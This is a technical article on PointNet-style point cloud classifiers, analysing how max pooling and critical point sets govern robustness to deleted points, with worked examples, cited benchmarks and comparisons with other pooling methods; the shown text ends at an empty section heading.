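# Max pooling, critical points and robustness to deleted points in PointNet-style classifiers

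## PointNet, max pooling and the deletion of points

PointNet (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) is a neural network that assigns a point cloud, a set of positions in three-dimensional space, to a class such as "chair" or "airplane". It computes a list of features for each point separately. Its central step, max pooling, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. Deleting a point that holds none of these values leaves the output unchanged, but deleting a few points that do hold them can change the predicted class. How many points an object can lose before its predicted class changes, and how much of this robustness anyone can prove, therefore depend heavily on the pooling layer.

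### Point clouds and the problem of order

A point cloud describes the surface of an object as a finite set of points, each with coordinates (x, y, z) and sometimes a colour or a surface direction. Laser scanners (lidar) and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and software can make them by sampling points from a computer-aided design (CAD) model. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026) explains that the format has no information about which points are neighbours on the surface, or where one object stops and the next begins. The points also have no inherent order, so swapping two entries in the list doesn't change the object, whereas swapping two pixels in a photograph changes the picture.

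A computer stores a set of n points as a list, which can be in any of n! orders, and a classifier f should give the same answer for all of them. Xie and Tong (2025), in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, write this requirement as f(ΠX) = f(X), where X is the matrix whose rows are the points and Π is any permutation matrix, which reorders those rows. An ordinary convolutional network does not satisfy this, so it could label the same chair differently when the points are listed in a different order.

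Xie and Tong describe three ways to deal with the arbitrary order of the input points. One is to sort the points into a standard order. Qi and colleagues object that no sorting rule in several dimensions is stable in general, so a tiny movement of one point can move it far along the list. Another is to train on many shuffled copies of each object, but this only encourages the network to ignore order, and there are too many orderings (n! for n points) to train on them all. The third is to combine the points with a symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, whose value does not depend on order. PointNet uses the maximum.

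### How PointNet computes a class

Let S be the point cloud. A small network h, the same for every point, maps each point x to K numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_K(x)$. The pooling layer then takes the maximum of each number over the whole cloud:

$$u_j(S) = \max_{x \in S} h_j(x), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

The resulting vector u(S) is the global feature. A further set of fully connected layers, the head γ, turns it into one score per class, so that

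$$f(S) = \gamma(u(S)),$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. In the basic version that Qi and colleagues tested, h has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, and the head has layers of 512 and 256 units before the class scores. (The full published network also contains two small alignment networks, which the formula leaves out.)

The usual sizes are n = 1,024 points and K = 1,024 features, which are equal only by coincidence. K is part of the design and stays fixed after training, whereas n can vary between inputs because a maximum can be taken over 600 numbers as well as over 1,024. Points can therefore be deleted from a PointNet input, and the rest is still a valid input with no gap to fill. Duplicating a point also has no effect on the output, and Qi and colleagues used this to pad small inputs to a standard size.

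Each $h_j$ is a function on 3D space, and when Qi and colleagues plotted some of them, they found that each gives high values in a particular region. So $u_j(S)$ measures how strongly the object reaches into region j, regardless of how many points lie there. In principle, this summary need not lose much information. Qi and colleagues prove that, with K large enough, a network of this form can approximate any continuous function of a point set as closely as desired. Continuity here is defined by the Hausdorff distance, under which two sets are close if every point of each has a near neighbour in the other. Their proof divides space into small cells and gives each cell its own feature, so that the global feature becomes a map of which cells the object occupies. In trained networks, the regions instead have varied shapes and spread across the whole space.

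All the information that reaches the head passes through max pooling. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) contrast this with pooling in image networks, which usually works on small windows, such as 2 × 2. In a point cloud classifier, each entry in the global feature is the maximum of about a thousand values, one per point.

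### ModelNet40 and the choice of the maximum

Most of the evidence about PointNet comes from one benchmark, ModelNet40. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced ModelNet, a collection of 151,128 CAD models in 660 categories, gathered largely from online model libraries. The 40-class version has 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly over the surface of each model and scaled them to fit in a unit sphere. The resulting point clouds are clean and cover every side of the object, so experiments on missing points have to remove them artificially.

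Qi and colleagues used ModelNet40 to compare several ways of dealing with order:

| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fully connected network, unsorted points | 24.2% |
| Fully connected network, sorted points | 45.0% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) over the list of points | 78.5% |
| Sum weighted by attention | 83.0% |
| Average pooling | 83.8% |
| Max pooling | 87.1% |

The three symmetric methods outperformed the others, and max pooling beat average pooling by 3.3 percentage points. The alignment networks raised PointNet's accuracy to 89.2%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because OmniVec, the best model in the table that Kamal and colleagues compiled, reaches 96.6%. The comparison was a good reason to prefer max pooling for accuracy in 2016, but it covered only intact clouds, so it does not show what happens when points are missing.

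### Deletion as a threat

In the deletion threat model, an adversary or a sensor fault removes up to k points from the cloud S without moving or adding any. The classifier receives the remaining points, which form a non-empty subset T of S.

PointNet tolerates deleted points much better than added ones. Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, tested a PointNet that scored 90.7% on clean ModelNet40 data. It averaged 87.6% when they removed between a quarter and three quarters of the points at random, but 12.1% when they added between 10 and 50 stray points inside the unit sphere. The formula for u(S) suggests why, though this is an inference that Ren and colleagues do not prove. Adding a point can raise a feature to any value that h can produce, whereas deleting points can only lower it to a value that some remaining point already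 has. A guarantee against deletion therefore does not cover added or shifted points.

Ren and colleagues list sensor dropout, occlusion (of an object by itself or by another object) and errors in cropping an object out of a larger scene among the causes of missing points. These causes don't all remove the same kind of subset, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

Random deletion is equally likely to remove any point, so the cloud gets sparser but keeps its outline. Losing a region removes neighbouring points together, as when a box hides the legs of a chair. Worst-case deletion removes the set of k points whose loss does the most damage, wherever they lie.

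Ren and colleagues measured random and regional loss of points separately. Their random test removes 522 of the 1,024 points on average over its five levels of severity, and lowers PointNet's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Their regional test removes between one and eight clusters of neighbouring points, 300 points in total on average, and lowers accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. The regional test reduces accuracy about four times as much with far fewer points removed, so the number of deleted points is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows how they were chosen.

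More recent results suggest that the amount of missing surface also matters. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) tested ten architectures, including PointNet, on a 10-class subset of ModelNet40 with 15 types of corruption. With ordinary training, mean accuracy was 88% when small pieces were cut out of the objects, but 43% under occlusion and 36% under simulated lidar scanning, both of which remove large parts of the surface. These are averages over all ten architectures, so they show the general difficulty of the task rather than PointNet's own performance.

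Neither benchmark tests worst-case deletion. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks, arguing that these measure worst-case performance and don't reflect the corruptions that occur in nature. That's reasonable for a benchmark of natural faults, but a classifier could score highly on it even if removing a handful of particular points would change the label.

### Margin, deletion radius, attacks and certificates

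To talk about the worst case precisely, let y be the class that the network predicts for the full cloud S, and let $f_c$ be the score of class c. The margin is the lead of y over its closest rival:

$$m(S) = f_y(S) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(S).$$

After a deletion, we compute the margin m(T) on the remaining set T, keeping y fixed. The prediction is unchanged as long as m(T) is positive. A large margin on S is encouraging, but it is not enough to determine how many points can be deleted before the prediction changes, because the margin may shrink slowly or quickly as points are removed.

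The deletion radius of S is the largest k such that no deletion of k or fewer points changes the predicted class. If no deletion changes it, the radius is n − 1, since at least one point must remain. The radius is defined for one input and one network, whether or not the prediction is correct, so a chair that the network labels "toilet" can also have a large radius.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, pose the same problem from the other direction. They ask for the smallest deletion that does change the class:

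$$\min_{T \subseteq S} \; |S| - |T| \quad \text{such that } T \text{ gets a different class from } S.$$

If d is the smallest number of points whose deletion changes the predicted class, the deletion radius is d − 1. Finding d by brute force is infeasible because a cloud of 1,024 points has about 3 × 10²³ subsets of ten points, and more than 10³⁰⁸ subsets in all. In practice, researchers look for lower and upper bounds on the radius.

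An attack is a search for a deletion that changes the class. If it succeeds by removing d points, the deletion radius is at most d − 1. In an example from Wicker and Kwiatkowska, deleting 32 of the 2,048 points in a figure of a man in a winter coat and hat makes a PointNet classify it as a plant, so the radius of that cloud is at most 31. It could be much smaller, because a better search might find a shorter list of points. A failed attack proves nothing about the radius unless the search provably covered every case.

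A deletion certificate is a proof, for one input, that the radius is at least some stated k. If someone could certify, say, k = 5 for the man in the winter coat, the radius would lie between 5 and 31. A stronger attack or a stronger proof could narrow that gap, and the radius would be known exactly only when the two bounds met.

Accuracy under random deletion is neither kind of bound. A random trial that changes the class counts as a very inefficient attack, and even a thousand trials that don't change it cover almost none of the possible deletions.

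A certificate for k covers random, regional and worst-case deletion alike, provided no more than k points are missing. This generality limits k, which must hold for even the worst choice of points. Sun and colleagues dismiss certified methods for a similar reason, remarking of image classifiers that these methods often give only a lower bound, which is of little help in the real world. For deletion, the usefulness of a certificate depends on the size of the bound. Regional losses in the tests by Ren and colleagues range from 100 to 500 points. For such losses, a certificate for 300 points would be very useful, but one for three points would be almost useless.

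### The disagreement about max pooling

Qi and colleagues attribute PointNet's robustness to its max pooling layer. The global feature depends only on a critical set, a limited number of points that attain the maxima, so removing other points does not change it. They use this to explain why the network's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points when half of the points were missing at random.

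Wicker and Kwiatkowska start from the same critical set but draw the opposite conclusion. They write that it may offer robustness in theory, but in practice it is "a weak point that can be exploited". An attacker who knows which points matter can ignore the others. This view is still current. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, write that max pooling makes models depend heavily on a few critical points, though they mention this as background and focus mostly on points that an attacker moves. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) cites earlier work in which the points with the most influence under pooling were often corrupted outliers, which is a weakness to added or displaced points, not to deletion.

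Researchers have used max pooling, and even the same small set of critical points, to explain both why PointNet tolerates missing data and why it fails when a few points are deleted. The two explanations don't directly contradict each other, since Qi and colleagues averaged over random deletions while Wicker and Kwiatkowska searched for harmful ones. Neither average accuracy nor a successful attack gives a lower bound on the deletion radius, and it is not obvious whether the critical set can provide one.

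## The critical point set and why other points can be deleted

Qi and colleagues explain PointNet's robustness with a theorem that associates two sets with every point cloud S. The critical set C_S is a subset of S, and the upper-bound shape N_S is a region of space that contains S. Any set of points that includes all of C_S and stays inside N_S gets exactly the same class scores as S. Deleting points can't take a cloud outside N_S, so the scores don't change as long as every point in C_S remains.

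### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 applies to a network of the form f(S) = γ(u(S)), where the global feature u(S) has K entries. For every cloud S there are sets C_S and N_S such that

$$\text{(a)}\quad f(T) = f(S) \ \text{ whenever } \ C_S \subseteq T \subseteq N_S, \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\quad |C_S| \le K.$$

(The printed version has a slip of notation. It places C_S and N_S in a collection of clouds that all have exactly n points, which, read literally, leaves no room for a smaller T. The proof never uses the size of T, so letting T be any set of points repairs this.)

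The proof constructs both sets. S is finite, so each feature j reaches its maximum at some point of S. Choose one such point for each feature and call it $x_j$. The critical set is the collection of these choices:

$$C_S = \{x_1, \dots, x_K\}, \qquad h_j(x_j) = u_j(S).$$

The upper-bound shape consists of all positions whose features nowhere exceed the global feature:

$$N_S = \{x : h_j(x) \le u_j(S) \text{ for every } j\}.$$

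Now take any T between the two sets and look at a single feature j.

1. T contains $x_j$, so the maximum over T is at least $h_j(x_j)$. Hence $u_j(T) \ge u_j(S)$.
2. Every point of T lies in N_S, so no point of T has a value above $u_j(S)$. Hence $u_j(T) \le u_j(S)$.
3. The two inequalities give $u_j(T) = u_j(S)$. This holds for every j, so u(T) = u(S).
4. The head γ receives the same vector in both cases, so f(T) = f(S).

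Part (b) holds because the construction chooses one point for each of the K features and may choose the same point more than once, so C_S has at most K points.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's training or the form of its head, so the theorem holds even for random weights. However, h must compute each point's features independently of the other points, which rules out networks that compute a point's features from its neighbours. Deleting non-critical points leaves every class score unchanged, so the predicted label and the margin stay the same too.

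If T is formed by deleting points from S, it automatically lies inside N_S, because no point of S exceeds the maximum over S. T therefore gives the same scores as S as long as it contains C_S. If C_S has m of the n points in S, any combination of the other n − m can be deleted, which gives $2^{n-m}$ different clouds with identical scores.

### A six-point example

The following made-up cloud has six points and three features, with the largest value of each feature in bold. (Point f has nothing to do with the network f.)

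| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | **9** | 2 | 1 |
| b | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | **7** | 2 |
| d | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| e | 3 | 3 | **8** |
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The global feature is u = (9, 7, 8). Suppose the head gives "chair" a score of $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ and the only other class a constant score of 19. The sum is 24, so the network predicts "chair" with a margin of 5.

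Point a has the largest first feature, c the largest second and e the largest third, so C_S = {a, c, e}. Deleting any or all of b, d and f leaves the maxima at 9, 7 and 8 and the margin at 5. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, so b contributes nothing to the first one even though its value of 8 is close to a's 9.

The upper-bound shape contains every position whose features are at most (9, 7, 8) in each entry. Adding a point with features (8, 7, 5) would have no effect, while adding one with features (1, 1, 9) would raise the third entry of u from 8 to 9.

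The theorem does not cover a cloud that has lost a, c or e. These points are critical to the exact value of u, so losing one changes u, but it need not change the predicted class. Even if all three are deleted, the remaining points b, d and f give u = (8, 6, 6), whose sum of 20 is still enough for "chair". *Learning to Sample* (Dovrat, Lang and Avidan, 2018) removed the whole critical set from each ModelNet40 test cloud, and PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. The paper concluded that "the critical set is not that critical". That is fair for the typical label, but an average over one particular deletion is weak evidence about the most harmful one.

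### How to draw the upper-bound shape

N_S has no convenient formula because h is a neural network, so Qi and colleagues find its shape by testing positions in a cube. The cube has edges of length 2, just large enough to hold the unit sphere into which they scale every object. They pass each position through h and keep it if all K of its values are no larger than the matching entries of u(S). They can test only finitely many positions, so the result is a sample of N_S and can miss details between the tested positions.

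In the PointNet paper's figures, the critical points roughly trace an object's skeleton, and the upper-bound shape N_S is the largest point cloud that still produces the same global feature. The paper also shows both sets for objects outside the training categories, such as a teapot, a rabbit and a human body. The upper-bound shapes of these objects contained more flat surfaces than expected, which the paper attributes to training mostly on man-made objects. N_S therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the object.

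Other researchers find that critical points follow an object's skeleton less closely. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, agree that critical points mark prominent regions but find the selection nearly random elsewhere. Tran, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis*, compared networks pre-trained in different ways, meaning first trained without class labels. In their pictures, one method sometimes produced sparse critical points, another tended to drop points along thin parts, and their own followed the skeleton more faithfully. These are all visual judgements of a few selected objects, so they are weak evidence about critical sets in general.

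Tran and colleagues also found that their method gave a thicker upper-bound shape, N_S, than the two alternatives, and they suggest this may make the network more robust to perturbed points. That's plausible for added points and for non-critical points that move a little, since a thicker N_S leaves more room for both. Thickness doesn't affect robustness to deletion, because a cloud that only loses points stays inside N_S however thin the shape is.

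### Two definitions of a critical point

Wicker and Kwiatkowska use the term "critical point set" as well, but their formula defines it through single deletions. A point belongs to the set if removing that point alone changes the pooled vector. To keep the two apart, call their set R_S:

$$R_S = \{x \in S : u(S \setminus \{x\}) \ne u(S)\}.$$

Removing x lowers feature j only if x is the only point that attains that feature's maximum. R_S therefore contains exactly the points that are the sole maximizer of at least one feature. Choosing one maximizer per feature always selects these points, so every possible critical set C_S contains R_S, although neither paper gives this argument. By the same reasoning, any subset of S that preserves u must contain all of R_S.

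Keeping C_S is therefore sufficient to preserve u, and keeping every point in R_S is necessary, because deleting any one of them changes u. When no feature's maximum is tied, only one choice of winners is possible, so the two sets are the same. In the six-point cloud, for example, both are {a, c, e}.

They differ when points tie for a maximum. Suppose we add a seventh point g with features (9, 1, 1) to the example. It ties with a on the first feature and is below the maximum on the other two, so u is still (9, 7, 8).

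| Definition | Six points | With g added | Enough to preserve u? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One winner per feature (C_S) | {a, c, e} | {a, c, e} or {g, c, e} | Yes |
| Points whose single removal changes u (R_S) | {a, c, e} | {c, e} | Not when there are ties |
| All points that attain some maximum | {a, c, e} | {a, c, e, g} | Yes |

With g present, neither a nor g is necessary, because either can replace the other. R_S therefore contains only c and e. Keeping only those two points gives u = (3, 7, 8), which sums to 18, so the network would no longer classify the input as "chair".

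Duplicated points are the extreme case. Suppose the stored list contains each of the original six points twice and a deletion removes one entry. No single deletion changes u, because a copy of the deleted point always remains, so R_S is empty and can't determine u = (9, 7, 8). C_S still has three entries, one copy each of a, c and e.

Such ties occur in practice, for instance when Qi and colleagues pad a small input with copies of one of its points. The copies leave u unchanged, but they remove the original point from R_S if it was the sole winner of any feature. Points can also tie without being duplicates. Many networks, including PointNet, use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU feature is zero at every point of a cloud, all n points tie for its maximum.

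Papers often merge these definitions. Just after their formula, Wicker and Kwiatkowska say that a point is in the set if its value is greater than or equal to all the others. This condition admits every tied point, so it describes the last row of the table instead. Levi and Gilboa attribute to PointNet a definition with a strict inequality, under which a critical point must beat every other point on some feature. That set is R_S, whereas the proof by Qi and colleagues only requires a point that attains the maximum. One of Levi and Gilboa's proofs relies on there always being at least one critical point, which is guaranteed by choosing one winner per feature but not by their strict inequality.

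Software usually avoids the problem. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Down-Sampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Nezhadarya, Taghavi and colleagues (2019) record the index of the point with the largest value for each feature, then remove duplicate indices. In a tie, this kind of search returns one of the tied points, so the output is a valid C_S, though which one may depend on the order of the points. This set is sufficient, so all the other points can be deleted, and finding it takes a single pass through h. It may not be the smallest sufficient set, because a point that ties for the maximum on two features could sometimes replace two separately chosen points.

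### How large critical sets are

By part (b) of the theorem, C_S contains at most K points. K and n are usually both 1,024, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that any point can be deleted. It guarantees this only when a cloud has more points than the network has features. For example, if n = 2,048 and K = 1,024, at least 1,024 points must lie outside C_S. Levi and Gilboa prove a similar result for gradients: at least n − K points have zero gradient, so moving one of them infinitesimally doesn't change the class scores. Their result also requires n to be larger than K.

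So the useful number is the critical set's measured size in trained networks. Wicker and Kwiatkowska counted critical points in 1,000 test models from ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per cloud. The counts clustered around 450 to 500, somewhat under a quarter of the cloud. Dovrat and colleagues measured the basic PointNet on the ModelNet40 test set with 1,024 points per cloud and found an average of 429 critical points, or 42%.

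If these counts are sizes of sufficient sets, roughly 1,550 to 1,600 points of a typical 2,048-point cloud could be deleted together without changing the scores, as could about 595 points of a typical 1,024-point cloud. The second cloud type is half as dense as the first, yet its critical set is almost as large. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks separately, but the result is what one would expect from max pooling. Extra points on the same surface are candidates for the same K maxima, and most of them supply none. A denser scan therefore tends to have a larger share of points that can be deleted without changing the scores.

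Both measurements are well below the limit of 1,024 because some points have the highest value on several features. With 1,024 features divided among 429 points, the average is 2.4 features per point. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Meyer and Reitmann (2026) attribute this to landmarks such as the tip of an airplane's nose or wing, which can have the highest value on many features at once. Flat areas supply few critical points. *Local-Area-Learning Network* (2020), which uses critical points to choose the centres of local regions, reports hardly any on the flat surfaces of airplane wings.

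A simplified example, which is not a result from these papers, shows why tips have this advantage. If every feature measured how far a point extends in some fixed direction, the leftmost point would have the highest value for "left". A pointed left wingtip would also have the highest value for "left and slightly up", "left and slightly forward" and many similar directions, so it would determine all of those features after max pooling. A point in the middle of a flat surface would determine none, because its neighbours would extend further in almost every direction. Real PointNet features respond to regions of many shapes, so the advantage of tips is less clear-cut, but nearby features can still have their highest value at the same point.

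Dovrat and colleagues ranked points by how many max-pooled features each one supplies. They kept the k highest-ranked points and fed them to the basic PointNet, which they had trained on full clouds. For comparison, they tried farthest point sampling, which spreads the kept points over the object without using the network.

| Points kept | Accuracy, points with most wins | Accuracy, farthest point sampling |
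| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 512 | 87.3% | 85.6% |
| 256 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| 128 | 76.0% | 68.1% |
| 64 | 45.6% | 49.4% |
| 32 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Theorem 2 explains the result at 512 points. Most critical sets are smaller than that, so the kept points usually include all of C_S, in which case the scores can't change. At 256 points, the selection has to leave out part of a typical critical set, so the theorem no longer guarantees the same scores, but accuracy drops by only one percentage point. Below 128 points, selecting by rank does worse than simply spreading the points out, probably because the highest-ranked points cover a few prominent parts of the object and leave no good substitute for the features of other parts.

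The size of a critical set also depends on training. Meyer and Reitmann put a small per-point network with 1,024 features in front of PointNet and trained the two together, so that PointNet received only the front network's critical points. The front network learned to concentrate its maxima on very few points. Only 40 to 60 of the 1,024 input points were critical, an average of 17 to 26 features per point, compared with 2.4 in the basic PointNet. After padding or trimming the selection to 64 points, their system reached 88.36% accuracy, against 91.09% for an ordinary PointNet with all 1,024 points. Theorem 2 doesn't rule out such a loss, because it guarantees only that the front network's pooled features stay the same when the other points are deleted. The PointNet that follows computes different features, whose maxima may come from the discarded points.

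## Which networks have the property, and how other poolings compare

Theorem 2 requires both max pooling and a per-point network h that computes each point's features from that point alone, so that deleting a point doesn't change the features of the others. Xie and Tong describe PointNet as having the same form as DeepSets, another network for sets, but with a maximum in place of the sum. The basic versions of both networks compute each point's features independently.

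Suppose instead that a point's features also depend on the rest of the cloud, written h(x; S). Deleting other points can then change the value that made a remaining point critical, or raise another point's value above it, so neither inequality in the proof still holds.

### The alignment networks in PointNet

The full PointNet does not meet the condition. Qi and colleagues added two alignment networks to make the result less dependent on how the object is positioned. The first takes the raw coordinates, computes 1,024 features per point, max-pools them and turns the result into a 3 × 3 matrix A. PointNet multiplies every point's coordinates by A. The second does the same at a later stage, where each point has 64 features, and produces a 64 × 64 matrix B. The features of a point x are therefore

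$$h(x; S) = h_2\big(B(S)\, h_1(A(S)\, x)\big),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the per-point layers before and after the second alignment.

A point that attains no maximum in the main pooling can still attain one in an alignment network. Deleting it changes the alignment matrix, which changes the features of every other point. In the six-point cloud, suppose an alignment network pools a single value, which is 4 at b and 3 at the other points, and then multiplies all features by a quarter of the pooled value. On the full cloud the factor is 1, so u is still (9, 7, 8) and "chair" wins by 24 to 19. Without b the factor is 3/4 and u is (6.75, 5.25, 6), whose sum of 18 is too low for "chair", so the class changes even though b is not in {a, c, e}.

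We can repair the theorem by applying its proof three times, an extension that Qi and colleagues do not give. Let $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ be critical sets of S for the first alignment network, the second alignment network and the main pooling. Suppose T is a subset of S that contains all three.

1. T contains $C_1$, so the first alignment network pools the same vector as before and produces the same A.
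2. Each remaining point therefore enters the second alignment network with the same features as before. T contains $C_2$, so B is also the same.
3. Each remaining point now has the same final features. T contains $C_3$, so u and all the class scores are the same.

In the example, the union of the three critical sets is {a, b, c, e}, so only d and f are free to delete. In general, each critical set has at most K = 1,024 points, so the union has at most 3K = 3,072. This bound guarantees a point that is free to delete only when the cloud has more than 3,072 points. The union may be much smaller in practice, but the previous section's average of 429 critical points does not measure it, because that count was for the basic PointNet.

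Qi and colleagues left the alignment networks out of their test with missing points, so the theorem in its original form applies to the network they tested.

Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode* that alignment networks are overly sensitive to corrupted data, but their evidence is weak. They used a PointNet whose pooling layer outputs the most common range of values of each feature instead of the maximum. With alignment networks, its accuracy was 69% on clean data and 58% when they added 50% outliers. Without alignment networks, it was 84% and 69%. Accuracy therefore fell less with alignment networks (11 percentage points) than without them (15). The lower accuracy with alignment networks could mean only that they work badly with this kind of pooling, and the results don't cover deleted points.

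### Preparing the input

Preprocessing can also break the condition. A common step centres the cloud on its mean and scales it to fit the unit sphere. If this happens after the deletion, every remaining point gets new coordinates. Removing a point x from a cloud of n points with mean c moves the mean by (c − x)/(n − 1). For 1,024 points in a unit sphere centred on c, that is at most about 0.001. Such a small shift would rarely change the class, but the scores are no longer exactly the same.

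Losing a whole region moves the mean further. If 300 of the 1,024 points disappear and their mean was 0.7 from the centre, the mean of the remaining 724 points moves by 300 × 0.7/724 ≈ 0.29, more than a quarter of the sphere's radius.

The theorem still applies if an experiment normalises the full cloud before deleting points. This isn't possible when a scanner has missed 300 points, because the full cloud's mean is unknown. The problem can be avoided by centring the cloud on the midpoint of its bounding box, a fix that follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Six extreme points determine the box and the point farthest from its centre determines the scale, so the theorem applies if those seven points are kept along with the critical set.

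Extra inputs can cause the same problem. Mukhaimar and colleagues gave some of their networks the surface normal at each point, estimated from 20 of its neighbours. Deleting a neighbour changes that estimate, so even a basic PointNet with these inputs does not satisfy Theorem 2.

### Networks that combine neighbouring points

Many later networks deliberately avoid processing every point independently, because a network that does so can't describe local structure. PointNet++ (Qi et al., 2017), the successor to PointNet, selects well-spread centre points, groups each centre with its neighbours, and applies a small PointNet to each group. The output for each group becomes the feature vector of its centre, and the next level repeats the process on the centres alone.

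PointNet++ chooses the centres by farthest-point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 3, 6 and 10, and we choose three centres starting from 0, the method picks 0, 10 and then 6. If we delete the point at 10, it picks 0, 6 and then 3, so the group around 10 disappears and a new one forms around 3. Deleting the point at 3 instead would leave the centres unchanged, because 3 was not one of them.

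PointNet++ therefore keeps a limited form of the property, although this too is a derivation and not a claim from the paper. If each group contains every point within a fixed radius of its centre, deleting points leaves the class scores unchanged as long as all the centres remain and every group keeps a point that attains the maximum of each local feature. In practice, the groups also have a maximum size, so deleting a member of a full group can let in a point that the limit had excluded. The argument then fails for that group.

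DGCNN, a graph-based network, is further from having the property. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, computes features for each linked pair and takes the maximum over those pairs. It also rebuilds the links at later layers, using the features it has just computed. Alonso and colleagues point out that even small coordinate shifts can alter these links. Deletion alters them directly, because each point appears in k neighbour lists on average, and each of those lists needs a replacement when the point is deleted. The replacement may have larger values than the deleted neighbour, so a deletion can raise features as well as lower them, unlike in the basic PointNet.

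Networks with self-attention compute each point's new features as a weighted average over many or all of the points. The weights are positive and add up to one, so removing any point changes the weights of the others and, except by coincidence, the resulting features.

A network can tolerate missing points well without exact invariance. In *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (2026) tested four networks that combine information across points. They trained each one on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points, then kept only 64 random points of each test cloud.

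| Network | How it combines points | 1,024 points | 64 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet++ | Groups within a radius | 92.4% | 35.5% |
| Point-TnT | Attention | 92.8% | 38.2% |
| DGCNN | Nearest neighbours | 93.3% | 4.6% |
| PointMLP | Local groups | 94.1% | 4.3% |

The two networks with the highest accuracy on full clouds fell almost to chance. A likely reason for DGCNN's drop is that it always uses the same number of neighbours. When only one point in 16 is left, those neighbours cover about 16 times as much of the surface, so the local features describe much larger regions than they did in training. The test did not include the original PointNet. The basic PointNet's 49.4% with 64 points in the previous section is not directly comparable, because that result used farthest point sampling.

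Ben Jmaa and Chaieb then built a version of PointNet++ with larger groups and fewer levels, and its accuracy stayed above 90% at every density they tested. This version still uses max pooling, which suggests that group size mattered more than the pooling. A comparison between two published networks can also reflect their training as much as their design. *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a network that scores 89.5% on ModelNet40 with 128 points, compared with 60.3% for its predecessor. The paper credits much of the gain to a training schedule that gradually exposes the network to more disturbed sets of points.

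Which points matter is also harder to determine in these networks. *DG-MVP* (Ren, Yang and Velipasalar, 2025) counted how many of 1,024 input points still contribute a value after max pooling, and found about 95 for PointNet++, 151 for DGCNN and 221 for GDANet, another point-based network. Deleting the remaining points would not change a PointNet's output, but it can change the output of these networks, because a point that contributes no value to the last pooling may already have affected the features of one that does. The same study trained the networks on computer models and tested them on real scans, which are often incomplete, and the networks that used more points were more accurate. This is weak evidence that using more points caused the improvement, because the study compared only three networks, which differ in many other ways.

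### Average, sum and attention pooling

Suppose now that h does treat every point separately, and only the pooling changes. Average pooling and attention pooling both compute a weighted average $g = \sum_i \alpha_i h(x_i)$, with positive weights that add up to one. For average pooling, every weight is 1/n. For attention pooling, in the form that Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, analyse, the network gives each point a positive number and divides it by the total over all points. Deleting a point x with weight α rescales the other weights, and a line of algebra gives the change in g:

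$$g' - g = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\big(g - h(x)\big).$$

This is zero only if the features of x exactly equal the weighted average. Under sum pooling the change is −h(x), which is zero only if every feature of x is zero. These poolings therefore have no counterpart to the large set of points that max pooling ignores.

The six-point cloud shows the difference. Under max pooling, point f wins nothing and a wins the first feature.

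| Pooling | All six points | Without f | Without a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | (9, 7, 8) | (9, 7, 8) | (8, 7, 8) |
| Average | (4, 3.33, 3.5) | (4.6, 3.8, 4) | (3, 3.6, 4) |
| Sum | (24, 20, 21) | (23, 19, 20) | (15, 18, 20) |
| Median | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | (3, 3, 3) | (2, 3, 3) |

The average moves a lot here because there are only six points. If a feature's values lie in a range of width R, deleting any k of n points moves its average by at most kR/n. With 1,024 points and values between 0 and 10, one deletion moves the average by less than 0.01 and 50 deletions move it by less than 0.5. But one deletion can lower the maximum by as much as 10 if no other point has a high value on that feature.

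Most deletions leave the output of max pooling unchanged, but there is no general limit on the damage from the rest, while average pooling changes slightly with every deletion. Average pooling is not necessarily safer, because the head of an average-pooled network is trained to separate classes by differences between averages, which may also be small. Attention pooling lacks average pooling's uniform limit on the effect of a deletion, because a single point can have a weight close to one.

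The average also depends on how densely each part of the surface is sampled. If a scanner records one wing of an airplane twice as densely as the other, the average shifts towards the first wing. Duplicating points, for example to pad a small cloud, also shifts the average but doesn't change the maximum. The sum has the further problem that removing half of the points at random roughly halves every entry, so the head receives a much smaller vector than those it was trained on.

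### Median, mode and sorted values

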